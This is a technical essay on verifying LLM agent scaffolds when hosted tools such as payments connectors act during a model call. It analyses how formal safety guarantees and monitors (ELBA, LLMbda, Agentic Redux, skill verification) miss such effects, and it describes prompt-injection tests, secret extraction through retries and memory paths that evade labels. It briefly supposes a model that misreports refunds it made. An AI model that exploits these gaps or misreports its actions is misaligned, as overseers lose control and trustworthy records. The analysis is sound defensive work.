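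Boogie checks an ordinary procedure's modifies clause by searching the procedure's body for assignments to global variables, and it rejects the procedure if the clause omits one of them. The equivalent code for a model call is on the servers of the provider and of the companies behind its connectors, where the verifier can't search it. If a scaffold's author leaves out the clause, no tool will report the omission.

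A wrong modifies clause is a more serious error inside a loop. Suppose the scaffold checks the total, then repeatedly asks the model to shorten its letter until it is under 100 words, and finally issues the refund. To verify a loop, Leino havocs every variable that the loop might change, including those in the modifies clauses of the procedures it calls. After that, the proof can rely only on what a loop invariant, a condition that holds before every iteration, guarantees about these variables. If `call_model` has no modifies clause, `refunded` is not havocked, so the proof still treats it as zero after any number of model calls. If the clause includes `refunded`, the programmer has to supply an invariant such as `refunded == 0`, and the proof fails because a model call can make that invariant false.

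### When the return-only abstraction is still sound

After a model call, the rest of the program needs some condition `F`, which may refer to both the text and the world. Under the return-only abstraction, we prove that `F` holds for every text in the old world. This proof is valid for the real call exactly when `F` holding for every text in the old world implies that it holds for every combination of text and new world the call can produce.

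In the refund example, `F` is `refunded <= 0`, and a refund during the call makes it false. If the program needed only `refunded >= 0`, the proof would still hold, provided that the connector can only add to the total. Applying this test directly requires knowing what the connector does, but in three situations the answer is clear even if little is known about the connector.

The simplest case is a request without hosted tools. The model then cannot change the world, so the return-only abstraction is sound for every property of the call. This remains true if the client runs tools, because the verifier can analyse the code that runs them. The abstraction is also sound for a hosted tool that only reads, such as OpenAI's older Gmail connector.

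Even then, everybody else has to leave the relevant state unchanged while the model is working. A call can take minutes, and a member of staff might issue a refund by hand in the meantime. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies cases in which an agent checks a file or an API response and something modifies it before the agent uses it. The paper introduces a benchmark of 66 realistic user tasks and three countermeasures, one of which monitors the state the agent has checked. Together, the countermeasures reduced the flaws in executed runs from 12% to 8%. The refund scaffold has the same kind of flaw, except that its own request to the model causes the change.

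The return-only abstraction is also sound if the call can change only `v`, the part of the world state that neither the program nor the property mentions. A faithful abstraction of the call would havoc `s` and `v`, so the condition before the call would be "`F` for every `s` and every `v`". Because `F` does not contain `v`, this is the same as "`F` for every `s`", which is what the return-only abstraction gives. For example, the model may draw a chart in a provider's container while it drafts the letter. If the scaffold never opens that container, the chart cannot affect a proof about refunds.

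The separation has to exist in the real systems, not only in variable names. A connector that can cancel orders but has no refund tool can still affect `refunded` if the shop's own software automatically refunds cancelled orders.

Finally, a proof can use the return-only abstraction if it assumes nothing about what the scaffold later reads from the world and claims nothing about the world. The verifier must havoc the result separately each time the scaffold reads a balance or a file after the call, since two readings of the same balance may differ. The property must concern only the scaffold's own variables, so that no condition in the proof refers to the world.

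The earlier scaffold that caps each payment at 50 euros meets this requirement. If a payments connector is added to its request, `assert(n <= 50)` still holds in every run, because `n` is the scaffold's own variable and the scaffold checks it after the call. The proof still shows that the scaffold never issues a refund above 50 euros. But with the same code and assertion, it no longer shows that the customer receives at most 50 euros, because that claim is about the world and the model may have paid out more through the connector.

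Copying part of the world into a variable can obscure this difference. Suppose the refund scaffold saved the total in a variable `r` before the model call, and its author asserted `r + 100 <= 100` after the refund. That assertion would hold even in the run where the customer receives 200 euros, because no connector can change `r`, which still contains the total from before the call.

### Memory that only the model reads

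Hosted memory lets one call change what a later call reads, which might seem to rule out the return-only abstraction. Suppose a customer tells the shop on Monday that she is a premium member and should always receive 50 euros, and the model saves this in a memory store. When she complains about a late parcel on Friday, the model reads the note and returns "50". Without the note, it would have returned "10".

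If memory is the only hosted tool, the proof for the scaffold with the 50-euro cap remains valid. It represents Friday's call as `havoc s`, which already covers "50" and any other text that a note could lead the model to write. The store is a variable that no condition in the proof mentions. A proof with two havocs must hold for every combination of Monday's and Friday's texts, so memory can make some combinations more likely but cannot produce one that the proof doesn't cover.

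This depends on using a fresh havoc for each call. Boogie gives division by zero an unknown value that is fixed for given arguments, so 1/0 always equals 1/0. Representing a model in the same way, as an unknown but fixed function of the prompt, would let the verifier prove that two calls with the same prompt return the same text. Random sampling makes that conclusion false, and memory would make it false even for a model that always chose its most likely next word.

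Letting the returned text vary arbitrarily is not enough if the scaffold reads the memory store itself. Suppose the scaffold records each refunded order in a document in the store, and issues a refund only if the order is not already listed. A proof that lets only the returned text vary assumes that this list does not change during a model call. If the model tidies the document while drafting a letter and deletes the older entries, the scaffold will refund those orders again when the customers next complain.

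A proof can also fail if it assumes that calls are independent. A shop might ask the model twice whether a large refund is justified, and pay only if both answers are yes. If each answer is a wrong yes 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in 10,000. But if the first call saves its conclusion in a shared store and the second call repeats it, both are wrong in about one case in 100. OpenAI's `previous_response_id` could have the same effect, since it includes the first answer in the second call's context. Even without shared memory, the same complaint may well mislead the same model twice. A proof by havoc avoids this mistake because it assumes nothing about probabilities and allows both answers to be wrong every time, but this also means it cannot establish the figure of one in 10,000.

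Memory can also lead to changes in other state when a later request includes a tool that can make them. For example, the note from Monday may lead the model to issue a refund through a payments connector on Friday. Letting the returned text vary does not cover the refund, so the proof needs the world-havoc abstraction for Friday's call. It can keep the return-only abstraction for Monday's call, which changed only the note.

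## How have verification tools and formal models of agents treated calls they cannot see into?

Program verification had this problem long before language models existed. A C program may call a library whose source the verifier does not have, or a function that has not been written yet. Someone must then supply a stand-in for the missing code and decide how much the stand-in is allowed to modify. Researchers who build formal models of agents make the same decision when they define a language model call. The four formal models discussed below all let the call return almost anything but do not let it change the outside world.

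### Functions without a body

CBMC, a verifier for C programs, has a companion tool called goto-instrument that can generate a body for any function without one. The CProver manual's *Automatically Generating Properties* lists five options:

| Option | What the generated body does |
|---|---|
| `nondet-return` (the default) | Does nothing and returns an arbitrary value |
| `havoc` | Also gives arbitrary values to global variables and to the data behind the parameters |
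| `assert-false` | Makes verification fail if the program can reach the call |
| `assume-false` | Treats the call as one that never returns |
| `assert-false-assume-false` | Combines the previous two |

The default corresponds to the return-only abstraction, and `havoc` roughly corresponds to the world-havoc abstraction. If the refund scaffold were a C program with `refunded` as a global variable, the default would hide the double refund and `havoc` would expose it. For a function that only computes a value, such as a square root, the default is sound and keeps the proof simple.

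An example in the manual shows how a missing function body can hide an error. A program adds up the numbers from 1 to 10 and calls an error function if the total is not 55. Its loop skips the first number, so the total is 54 and the program makes the call. But the error function has no body, so CBMC reports success. Once goto-instrument gives the program's error functions bodies that fail when reached, CBMC finds the mistake. It also reports a second error, which can occur only if `rand()` returns a negative number. The C library's `rand()` never does, so this looks like a false alarm caused by letting `rand()` return any integer.

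Even `havoc` can miss changes. The user can limit it to globals and parameters whose names match a pattern, and a mistake in the pattern can leave out a variable that should change. If a function receives the first item of a linked list, the generated body changes that item but does not follow its pointer to the next one. For an array of unknown size, goto-instrument prints a diagnostic and leaves the array unchanged. If a scaffold kept its customers' refund totals in such an array, the generated body would leave those totals unchanged even with `havoc` switched on.

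No option can overwrite something that is not in the program, such as the refund total in the payment company's records. Whoever writes the proof has to add a ghost variable for it, which is a variable that exists only for the proof.

### Guessing what a function may change

Frama-C, another platform for analysing C programs, calls frame conditions "assigns clauses". In 2009, when a function had neither code nor a contract, Frama-C generated an assigns clause from the function's prototype, the line that gives its name, parameters and return type. *Best approach when specifying regular C functions from stdlib?* (2009), a thread on the tool's mailing list, explains that assuming a call might change every location in memory "would prevent the analyses saying something useful".

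The same message includes a warning that the generated clause may be wrong. If a function takes a pointer to an integer and an integer `l`, the pointer may refer to one integer or to an array of `l` integers, and the prototype does not show which. Users should therefore review the generated clauses or, better, write their own contracts.

For a model call, such a guess would almost certainly leave out the world state. A prototype such as `char *call_model(const char *prompt)` includes a prompt and a reply, but no reference to a payment record.

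*Ghost variables and function prototypes* (Hollas, 2011) raised this problem on the same mailing list. The Frama-C developer Pascal Cuoq had told users who disliked the generated clauses to write them by hand or build a plug-in to generate them. Hollas replied that no plug-in could do this from a prototype alone, because the function might modify anything global, including ghost variables. In his example, verification was unsound unless the user supplied a correct clause. The refund total would also be a ghost variable, so his objection applies to a scaffold with a hosted payments connector.

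A wrong clause can even let a tool prove an assertion that is always false. In *bad default assigns generation*, the user pherrmann (2011) reported that Frama-C had added an "assigns nothing" clause to the contract of a function called `copy`, although another part of the contract described changes to two cells of an array. Jessie, a Frama-C plug-in for proofs, then proved `assert(0)`, C's version of `assert(false)`, after a call to `copy`. Presumably the contract now contradicted itself, like the careless summary in Donaldson's example. The developers fixed the bug in the October 2011 release.

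A programmer can look for such contradictions by placing `assert(0)` after a call and checking that the proof fails. This test would not reveal that a model call's frame condition omits the world state, because the empty clause contradicts nothing else in the scaffold's specification. The assertion would fail as it should, and the verifier would still approve the double refund.

### Stubs that keep side effects

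Tkachuk and Dwyer (2003), in *Adapting Side Effects Analysis for Modular Program Model Checking*, seek a middle course between assuming that a call changes nothing and assuming that it changes everything. They divide a Java program into a unit, the classes that matter for the property being checked, and an environment, the rest of the program. Their tool replaces the environment with stubs, short substitute methods that keep only the environment's possible effects on the unit's data.

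The tool first discards environment classes that cannot refer to the unit's data, which it can tell from packages and inheritance without reading the methods. It analyses the remaining methods to find which of the unit's fields each one may change and what values it may assign. It then writes those changes into a stub, with a call to `choose()` wherever the real method might or might not make a change. A model checker explores all possible runs of a program, so it tries both outcomes.

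In their example, a buffer keeps a list of watchers that should hear about updates. Its `register` method always increases the watcher's count of attempts. If the watcher is new, the method marks it as registered and returns true. Otherwise, it increases a count of aborted attempts and returns false. The most precise stub for this method works roughly as follows:

```
register(w):
    w.attempts := any integer
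    if choose():
        if choose(): w.registered := true
        return true
    else:
        if choose(): w.aborts := any integer
        return false
```

A simpler stub would make all three changes optional and return either true or false. It would be sound but would allow impossible runs, such as one that registers the watcher and also counts an abort. Tkachuk and Dwyer exclude many of these runs by finding the changes that occur in every execution and by analysing each return statement separately.

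Too little detail in a stub produces false alarms. When the stub for fetching a watcher could return any watcher in the program, the model checker reported that an unregistered watcher had received an update. After Tkachuk and Dwyer restricted the stub to watchers in the buffer, the false alarm disappeared and the checker found a real race condition, an error that depends on the order in which threads run.

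They also tried the method on larger programs. In a framework for running simulations in parallel, the initial filter cut the classes that needed closer analysis from 431 to 31. The model checker then found a deadlock that had gone unnoticed even though more than ten simulation programs had used the framework. For a simulator of the MD-11 aircraft's autopilot, the filter cut 1,474 classes to 41. Within minutes, the checker found a case in which the pilot would be wrong about which mode the autopilot was in, though this also required a hand-written model of the pilot's beliefs. In both cases, the tool assumed that the environment never runs forever, blocks indefinitely or acquires a lock.

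A stub for a model call could follow the same pattern, returning arbitrary text and optionally issuing a refund. But Tkachuk and Dwyer derive their stubs from source code, and a scaffold's author doesn't have the code behind a hosted tool. The scaffold's author also can't tie an effect to the reply, as the `register` stub ties registration to the value `true`, because a model may report a refund it never made or make one without mentioning it.

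*Automated Environment Generation for Software Model Checking* (Tkachuk, Dwyer and Pasareanu) lets users state assumptions about code that does not exist yet and check them once the code is written. Users may never be able to make that check for a tool on another company's server.

Their environments also include drivers, which run in their own threads and can call the unit's methods at any time. By default, the tool lets drivers call these methods in any order, because omitting any way the environment can influence the unit would make the reasoning unsound. Hosted tools can act as drivers too. Suppose the shop runs its own MCP server inside the same program as the scaffold. While the scaffold waits for the model, the provider can contact that server and trigger a method that changes one of the scaffold's variables. Even a proof about the scaffold's own variables must then allow for changes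 during the call.

### What a model call does in four formal models

Researchers have recently tried to prove that agents as a whole are safe, which requires defining exactly what a model call does. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) requires the model to answer with a program that passes a type checker. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents Agentic Redux, a design in which agents propose changes and a central component accepts or rejects them. Metere verifies skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts.

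| Formal model | What the model call produces | What the call itself changes |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda calculus | A sampled reply, which the interpreter parses and runs as code | The conversation |
| Language-based agent control | Any program, which the rule passes on if it has the required type | Nothing |
| Agentic Redux | Any response, which an agent may turn into a proposal | Nothing, since only the central component changes the shared state |
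| Metere's skill verification | A tool request, a message to the user or the end of the turn | Nothing, until the runtime lets a request through |

Each of these formal models lets an agent write files or spend money, but only after the language model has replied and only through code that the proof covers. This describes client-run tools well, but a hosted tool can act before the reply or change something that the formal model does not represent.

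### Safeguards that inspect the reply

Zhou and colleagues implemented their approach in ELBA, a library for Haskell, whose types show which effects a program can have. The scaffold's author specifies the type of answer, and ELBA prompts the model for a program. If the program has the wrong type, ELBA sends the error back to the model for another attempt. ELBA runs the program only after it passes the type check.

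One example from Zhou and colleagues is a public calculator that asks the model for an integer. A malicious user tells it to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. The model may well write a program that does both, but a program that deletes files does not have the type of a plain integer, so ELBA never runs it. They conclude that the calculator is safe to offer as a public web service.

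The formal rule for a successful model call is, in simplified notation:

```
(agent definitions prompt, κ)  →  (program, κ)
```

The symbol κ stands for the rest of the state, such as the program's memory and its history of input and output. This part is the same on both sides, so calling the model does not change it. The model is an arbitrary function that takes the prompt and the available definitions and outputs a program.

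Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call a model. They replace each model call with ordinary code that queries the same function and runs the result, then show that the two versions can make the same sequences of tool calls. These sequences contain only the calls that the running program makes.

Now suppose the calculator's request includes a hosted connector with a tool for deleting files. The model can delete files while working on its answer and then return the program `120`, which passes the type check because it is an integer. The calculator is no longer safe to offer to the public, even though the theorem is still true. The theorem concerns the effects of programs that ELBA runs, and the deletion is not one of them.

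Such a request breaks a condition that Zhou and colleagues state for their guarantee. The entire agentic system, including the scaffold and its retry logic, must be written in the typed language, and a tool on a provider's server is not. They do not mention tools that the provider runs. Their own example is an agent that compiles bibliographies. It looks up papers through functions in the typed library, and the types let it write only records that came from the database DBLP. In a test on 100 topics, none of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 for an ordinary agent with a web search tool.

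Hosted tools would also make ELBA's retries risky. The retries are harmless now because ELBA retries only after type errors, which occur before any tool call. ELBA averaged 0.13 retries per run in one set of benchmarks. With a payments connector attached, each retry would be another API call in which the model could issue a refund.

In a severe security test of ELBA, researchers replaced a model's whole prompt with any text it read that contained an attacker's instructions, so that the model would carry them out. With policies enabled, ELBA blocked all 735 attacks for each of the four models, whereas between 114 and 310 succeeded without policies, depending on the model. The test provides good evidence of ELBA's security for tools that the typed program runs, but little evidence about hosted tools, because the attacker could act only through programs that ELBA checked and supervised.

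Metere's safeguard also acts between the model's output and the world. A tool request, which he calls an envelope, contains an operation, its arguments and the model's reasoning. Each skill has a manifest listing the capabilities it may use, such as reading files or opening network connections. He wants to prove capability containment, meaning that every capability in a session's record is on that list, even those in requests the runtime refused.

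He needs to know only that the runtime can intercept every envelope from the model before it reaches a host API, the interface through which the request takes effect. This makes exhaustive checking practical. With ten declared capabilities, each request falls into one of eleven classes, one for each capability and one for anything outside the list. A session of eight requests has about 210 million possible sequences of classes, which a computer can enumerate.

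Metere says that every harness that adopts SKILL.md, a file convention for skills, meets the interception condition. This seems too broad. OpenAI's hosted shell also loads skills, and it can run the model's commands before the scaffold receives anything. A harness could also adopt the convention for its own skills and still attach a payments connector to its requests. OpenAI's approval step for remote MCP tools would let the runtime intervene, but only if the developer leaves it on.

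If the model issues a refund through a hosted connector, the session record contains no envelope for it. Every capability in the record may still be on the manifest's list, so containment can still hold. But Metere uses containment to conclude further that the observable side effects correspond one to one with the calls that the audit log lists as approved and executed. That step requires a log of every executed effect, and this log is missing the refund. His proof is still valid, but it does not apply to a deployment that fails its conditions. He states the interception assumption without an exception for tools that the provider runs.

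### Programs that contain their own version of the world

In the LLMbda calculus, the interpreter adds the model's reply to the conversation, then parses it as code and runs it. Running an expression can change no state other than the conversation. Garby and colleagues write tools in the calculus as functions that take a representation of the world and return an updated one. Their banking agent has eleven such tools. They argue that the agent cannot distinguish this arrangement from real side effects, which is reasonable for tools that the program itself runs.

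Each value in the calculus has a label for its origin, such as "untrusted" or "secret", and every computation passes the labels on. The main theorem, checked in Lean, is that data an observer is not allowed to see cannot influence what the observer does see, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The program can protect its main conversation from untrusted text by having the model read that text in a temporary, emptied conversation and then discarding that conversation.

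This isolation works because information passes from one model call to the next only through the conversation and labelled values. A hosted memory store would add another path. While reading a malicious email in the temporary conversation, the model could save a note to the store, then read it during a later call in the main conversation. The attacker's text would arrive there without an "untrusted" label. The note would also break the assumption that a reply's probabilities depend only on the conversation.

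A hosted tool would cause a different problem for the banking agent, which practises before it acts. The agent asks the model for code, runs the code on an artificial version of the bank, and asks for corrections until it works. It acts on the real accounts only after that. But the requests for code go to the real provider even during practice, so if they included a payments connector, the model could make a real payment.

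In the setup that Garby and colleagues describe, the interpreter sends the conversation to the provider and passes the text of the response back to the program. If the requests contain no hosted tools, none of these problems arises. In their conclusion, the researchers acknowledge a related limitation, which is that they assume all data sources are inside the program, and they write that a better model would allow interaction with external data and tools. The main text does not discuss tools that the provider runs during a call.

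Garby and colleagues describe a weakness at the edge of CaMeL, an earlier defence against attacks hidden in text. CaMeL tracks the flow of data inside its own interpreter, but an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter restarts failed attempts. Whether an attempt fails can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can trigger repeated attempts could extract the secret one bit at a time. A hosted memory store would leave a similar gap on the provider's side.

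Sterling's Agentic Redux also keeps its own version of the world, a shared state that only a central component, the meta-agent, can change. Each agent sees part of this state and may propose a change. The meta-agent accepts a proposal only if the new state satisfies all the declared rules, and it records every decision in a permanent log. Sterling proves that the rules hold whatever responses and order of events an oracle chooses, and that the log faithfully records every decision.

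Sterling's example is a system with a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 and agent B can spend $60,000, so if both act independently, they may spend $105,000. In Agentic Redux, both must send proposals to the meta-agent, which rejects whichever one would exceed the budget.

A hosted payment tool would bring the overspending back. Suppose agent A consults a model with a payments connector attached, and the model spends $45,000 during the call. Agent A then proposes nothing. The shared state still shows no spending, so when agent B proposes $60,000, the meta-agent accepts. The real total is now $105,000. The log correctly records the meta-agent's only decision, but an auditor reading it would not find the $45,000 payment.

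Sterling lets an agent consult a language model or "any other tool" before it makes a proposal. The threat model includes tool errors that lead to bad proposals, but not tools that spend the budget themselves. Sterling also leaves the harness and the sandbox out of scope and assumes they work. If the shared state represents the money in the account, the hosted payment breaks the condition that only the meta-agent can change that state. But if it represents only the recorded figures, the theorem still applies and the payment falls outside the model.

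Because real software has bugs, Sterling also recommends a layer around each agent that monitors for behaviour the types should prevent. A layer on the customer's side could block the payment only if it controlled which tools the request contained or if the provider asked for approval first.

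## Does the response record what the hosted tools changed?

A programmer could fairly object that the response shows the refund the model made. When the model uses a hosted tool, the provider normally lists the call in the response, next to the text. The shop's scaffold could read that list, see that the model has already paid the customer, and avoid a double refund by skipping its own. If the response contains evidence of every side effect, a proof that lets the whole response vary might seem to cover the side effects too.

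### What the entries contain

The entries that list hosted calls form the tool-call record. If the model refunded 100 euros through a payments server on OpenAI's API, the response would include an entry roughly like this:

```
type:          mcp_call
server_label:  payments
name:          create_refund
arguments:     {"order": 5512, "amount": 100}
output:        {"status": "succeeded"}
error:         none
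```

The model chose the arguments, and the remote server returned the output. A single response can contain several such entries. *Class ResponseOutputItem.McpCall*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, also lists a status, such as "completed" or "failed", and the identifier of the approval request if there was one. Anthropic uses two entries for each call, a request and a result, which share an identifier.

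| Entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| OpenAI `mcp_list_tools` | The tools that the API imported from a remote server |
| OpenAI `mcp_call` | The server, tool, arguments, output or error, and status |
| Anthropic `server_tool_use` | The name and input of a tool that Anthropic runs |
| Anthropic result block, such as `web_search_tool_result` | The result or an error code |
| Anthropic `mcp_tool_use` | The remote server, tool and input |
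| Anthropic `mcp_tool_result` | The server's output and whether it was an error |
| Anthropic `mcp_tool_listing` (beta) | The name, description and input format of each of a server's tools |

The record is much better evidence than the model's letter. OpenAI creates an `mcp_call` entry when its API contacts the remote server, and a false claim in the letter doesn't create one.

### Code that reads only the text

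Many scaffolds never read the record. The sample programs in OpenAI's MCP guide print only the reply's text, in most languages through a shortcut called `output_text`. A developer who copies one gets a scaffold that receives the `mcp_call` entry but doesn't use it.

Client libraries can also discard entries before the scaffold's own code runs. Symfony, a framework for the programming language PHP, converts each of OpenAI's entries into an object that a program can inspect. But according to Symfony's *OpenAI Server Tools*, its `asText()` method returns only the answer, and a streamed response, which arrives piece by piece as the model writes, doesn't include the results of hosted tools. Turning on streaming to make a chat window feel faster would therefore remove the evidence of a refund made by a hosted tool. Symfony also warns that responses from Anthropic's newer web search contain code-execution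 blocks that its converter doesn't handle.

OpenAI also leaves some results out of the response unless the scaffold requests them. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an `include` parameter that adds Code Interpreter outputs, file search passages and web search sources. In *BUG: Code Interpreter in Responses API is broken*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reported that setting this parameter had fixed the missing outputs. OpenAI says the request to retrieve an earlier response accepts the same values, so an auditor may be able to recover missing outputs while OpenAI still stores the response. The parameter has no option for MCP outputs.

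### Calls made from inside a program

A model can write a program that calls other tools. The provider and the settings determine whether the response includes a separate entry for each of those calls.

On Anthropic's API, a web search made from inside the code container normally has its own request and result entries in the response, with a `caller` field that identifies the code that made it. In the newest version of the search tool, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, changing `response_inclusion` from the default "full" to "excluded" drops both entries for any search whose result a completed program has already used. The response also has a counter of web searches for billing, which presumably still includes the dropped ones, but it doesn't show what the model searched for.

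A search missing from the response matters little for a proof about refunds. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, code in the container cannot call tools from the MCP connector. A refund made through that connector therefore cannot be one of the nested calls that the setting removes from the response.

OpenAI's guide *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes how the model can write JavaScript that calls remote MCP tools, the hosted shell and Code Interpreter. The response contains the program's source code, its final output and a separate entry for each client-run function it calls. The guide's list of new response entries doesn't cover hosted calls made by the program, so a developer who relies on the record should test whether they appear. The source code is a poor substitute for a record of those calls because it shows only what the program could do. For example, if a loop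 refunds every order in a list, the number of refunds depends on the length of the list, which may have come from another tool. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for actions that write.

The details may also be missing from the model's context. Both providers keep intermediate results out of it, so if a program tries three refunds and prints only "done", the model writes its letter without the three results.

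### What an entry leaves out

A response can list every tool call without recording what the calls changed. An `mcp_call` entry records a message to a remote server and the server's reply, but the refund happens in the payment company's database. If the connection breaks after the server issues the refund but before it replies, the entry may contain an error even though the customer has the money. OpenAI uses the same `error` field for connection failures and for tools that failed to run, so the scaffold can't treat every error as proof that nothing changed.

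An entry can also omit later consequences, such as the shop's automatic refund of an order the model cancelled. The record doesn't always identify the account either. OpenAI removes the access token from the response to prevent leaks. If a shop has separate tokens for its French and German accounts, the entry alone may therefore not show which account paid.

The response leaves out more when the tool is code execution. For a Bash command, Anthropic returns the printed output, any error messages, a return code and identifiers for files saved to the output directory. Suppose the model runs `python /tmp/cleanup.py`, which deletes ten files and prints "done". The response contains the command, "done" and a return code of 0, but not the names of the deleted files. To identify them, an auditor would need the script, which the model may have written during an earlier request.

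Anthropic's file-editing tool records more. Its result for an edit includes the old and new lines. When the model creates a file, the result shows whether a file with that name already existed, but not what that file contained.

OpenAI's Code Interpreter attaches references to new files to the model's next message instead of the entry for the code. In the same forum thread, a developer complained that these references were missing most of the time when one family of reasoning models produced a file. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but a scaffold shouldn't take an empty list of references to mean that the model created no files.

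For web searches, the record contains the address and title of each page, but Anthropic encrypts the page content. The scaffold can send this content back in a later request but cannot read it. If a hostile sentence on a page led the model to issue a refund, an auditor would have to visit the page to find the sentence, and the page might have changed since the search.

### What a proof has to assume

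Suppose the shop changes its scaffold to pay only if the record lists no refund. A proof that havocs the whole response lets the record vary as well as the text. But if the proof keeps the world state fixed, `refunded` is still zero even in runs where the record lists a refund. The proof therefore still omits the real run, in which the record lists a refund and the customer has been paid.

Letting the world state vary too restores the missing run, but it also adds runs in which the customer has received 100 euros and the record is empty. In those runs the scaffold pays again, so the proof fails. The verifier has no information linking the record to the payment company's database, so somebody has to state that connection as an assumption.

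Let the record consist of the entries `e1` to `en`. For each entry `e`, let `Eff(e)` be the set of pairs of world states `(u, u')` such that the recorded call can change `u` into `u'` and return the recorded output. If `w` is the world before the model call and `w'` the world after it, the assumption is:

```
there are worlds w0, w1, ..., wn such that
    w0 = w   and   wn = w'
    and (w(i-1), wi) is in Eff(ei) for every i from 1 to n
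```

This assumption makes the record truthful, because each entry must match a step that happened, and complete, because those steps must account for the whole difference between `w` and `w'`. If the API runs several calls at once, the entries only have to match the steps in some order. For an empty record, the formula reduces to `w' = w`. The return-only abstraction assumes this equality for every call, not only for calls with an empty record.

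The refund scaffold needs only a weaker version. Let `requested(log)` be the sum of all the refunds that the model requested, whether or not they succeeded. The proof can then assume that the total rose by no more than this amount:

```
if refunded == 0:
    r := refunded                          // total before the call
    havoc s, log, refunded                 // the model call
    assume refunded <= r + requested(log)
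    if requested(log) == 0:
        refund(100)
        assert(refunded <= 100)
    send(s)
```

If the record lists no refund requests, the total after the call is at most zero, so the scaffold's payment raises it to at most 100 and the assertion holds. Because `requested` does not depend on the server's output, a server that wrongly reported that a refund had failed could not cause the scaffold to pay twice. However, a customer whose refund did fail gets nothing until somebody notices.

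Unlike the loop invariant or the scaffold's own checks, this assumption is not something the verifier can test, and the `assume` statement discards even real runs that break it. The proof is only as good as the following people and systems:

| Who or what the proof trusts | What must be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The response lists every hosted call with its real input | A nested call has no entry |
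| The remote server's operator | Each tool does only what the proof's author expects | The operator changes the code behind a tool's name |
| Systems connected to that server | They make no further relevant changes | The shop's software refunds a cancelled order |
| The client library | The scaffold receives every entry | The library drops entries from streamed responses |
| The scaffold's author | The code reads the record correctly | A request for a full refund contains no amount, and the code counts it as zero |
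| Other users of the account | They leave the refund total alone during the call | A member of staff issues a refund by hand |

The provider is probably the easiest to trust, since it has little reason to falsify a list that its customers use for debugging. The operator of an unfamiliar MCP server is harder to trust, because the record contains only the output that the server returned.

The table leaves out the model because the proof already allows for any text and any list of calls, even if the model chooses a harmful tool or misreports the result. The proof only requires the list to be accurate.

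### Using the record after the call

Even with a perfect record, the scaffold learns about a refund only after the model has requested it. Suppose we move the assertion to the end of the program, so that it also covers runs in which the scaffold pays nothing. The model may have refunded the order's full 250 euros through the connector. The record lists that refund correctly and the scaffold doesn't add another, but the total is still 250 euros, so the assertion fails, and no check the scaffold makes after the call can repair the proof.

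Reading the record as it arrives doesn't help much. OpenAI's *Responses* lists streaming events that report when an MCP call's arguments are final and when the call is in progress, has completed or has failed. A scaffold could notice the refund while the model is still writing its letter. But these events only report progress, and the API doesn't wait for the scaffold to react unless the call needs approval.

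A record can still help limit the damage. When the scaffold finds an unexpected refund, it can stop the rest of its work and alert staff, who can contact the customer. If the model wrongly edited a document in a memory store, the record can help someone find the version to restore. If the model sent an email, the record may at least show who received it.

The shop should save the entries itself if it needs them for an audit. OpenAI recommends reviewing, and optionally logging, all data that a scaffold shares with a remote server. Its API also has a request that deletes a stored response. If the response never reaches the scaffold, the shop may have no local record to save.

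The scaffold can also use the entries to decide what to check again. If the record mentions order 5512, the scaffold can look up that order's current refund total with the payment company before it pays, and rely on that figure instead of the MCP server's account. If there is only one order, the scaffold might as well make this check after every model call and ignore the record. Rereading a store of 10,000 documents would be slow, and the record could narrow the check to the three documents the model edited. Skipping the other 9,997 is safe only if the record is complete and nobody else has changed them.

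## Can effects happen after a call returns, or when it never returns?

Checking the refund total after a model call prevents a double refund only if the call has finished changing the world state by then. The proofs so far assume it has, because they place a single havoc of the world state at the line where the call returns. But some hosted tools run during the next request, and others run during a call whose response never arrives. A client library may also send the same request several times, and a background task can keep running after the scaffold has continued to its next step.

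### Hosted tools that wait for the next request

Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel, and the shop's request to Claude includes the payments connector and a client-run tool for looking up delivery dates. If Claude calls both tools together, Anthropic's API returns with the stop reason `tool_use` and runs the refund only after the scaffold sends back the delivery date.

The first response contains the request for the refund but no result, and nothing else marks the refund as pending. A scaffold that checks the total at this point correctly finds zero:

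```
s, log := call_model(complaint)     // requests a refund and a delivery date
d := look_up_delivery(order)
if refunded == 0:
    refund(100)
    s, log := continue_call(d)      // the requested refund runs here
    assert(refunded <= 100)
else:
    refer_to_staff(order)
```

If the proof havocs the world state only at the first call, the verifier accepts this program, because the check guarantees that the total is zero just before the scaffold pays. In the real run, however, the customer receives 200 euros. The continuation therefore needs its own havoc of the world state, even though it seems only to deliver a tool's result. The first request needs one too, because any hosted call that already has a result in the first response has taken effect. The scaffold's author can fix the scaffold itself by letting the model finish its turn before the scaffold checks the total and pays.

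When Anthropic's API reaches its iteration limit, it pauses the turn and returns the stop reason `pause_turn`. The paused response may end with a hosted call that has not run. If so, the API runs that call first when the scaffold sends the response back. The turn may pause again, so Anthropic recommends continuing in a loop until the stop reason changes, with a cap on the number of continuations. In a proof, the havoc goes inside this loop. If the scaffold stops at its cap, the pending call presumably never runs, but earlier hosted calls in the same turn have already had their effects.

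Deferred calls also make the tool-call record harder to use. After a mixed turn, the second response contains the result of the refund but not the request, which held the amount. A function that adds up the refunds requested in that response would return zero, even though the total rose by 100 euros. The earlier assumption that the total rises by no more than the refunds requested in the response is therefore false for the continuation. To make it true, the scaffold has to keep a list of requests that have no results yet and add them to the requests in the next response.

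The delay gives the scaffold a chance to intervene. It can read the refund's arguments and abandon the turn, or it can remove the connector from the next request, in which case the API rejects that request with an error. But the scaffold gets this chance only when the model calls both kinds of tool together or the turn pauses before a hosted tool has run, so a proof cannot rely on it.

### When the response never arrives

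If a call times out or the connection drops, the scaffold receives an exception instead of a letter. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, explains that after such a failure in any POST request, the type that model calls use, the client doesn't know whether the server made the change, or even whether it finished processing the request. A payments connector may have refunded the customer before the connection broke.

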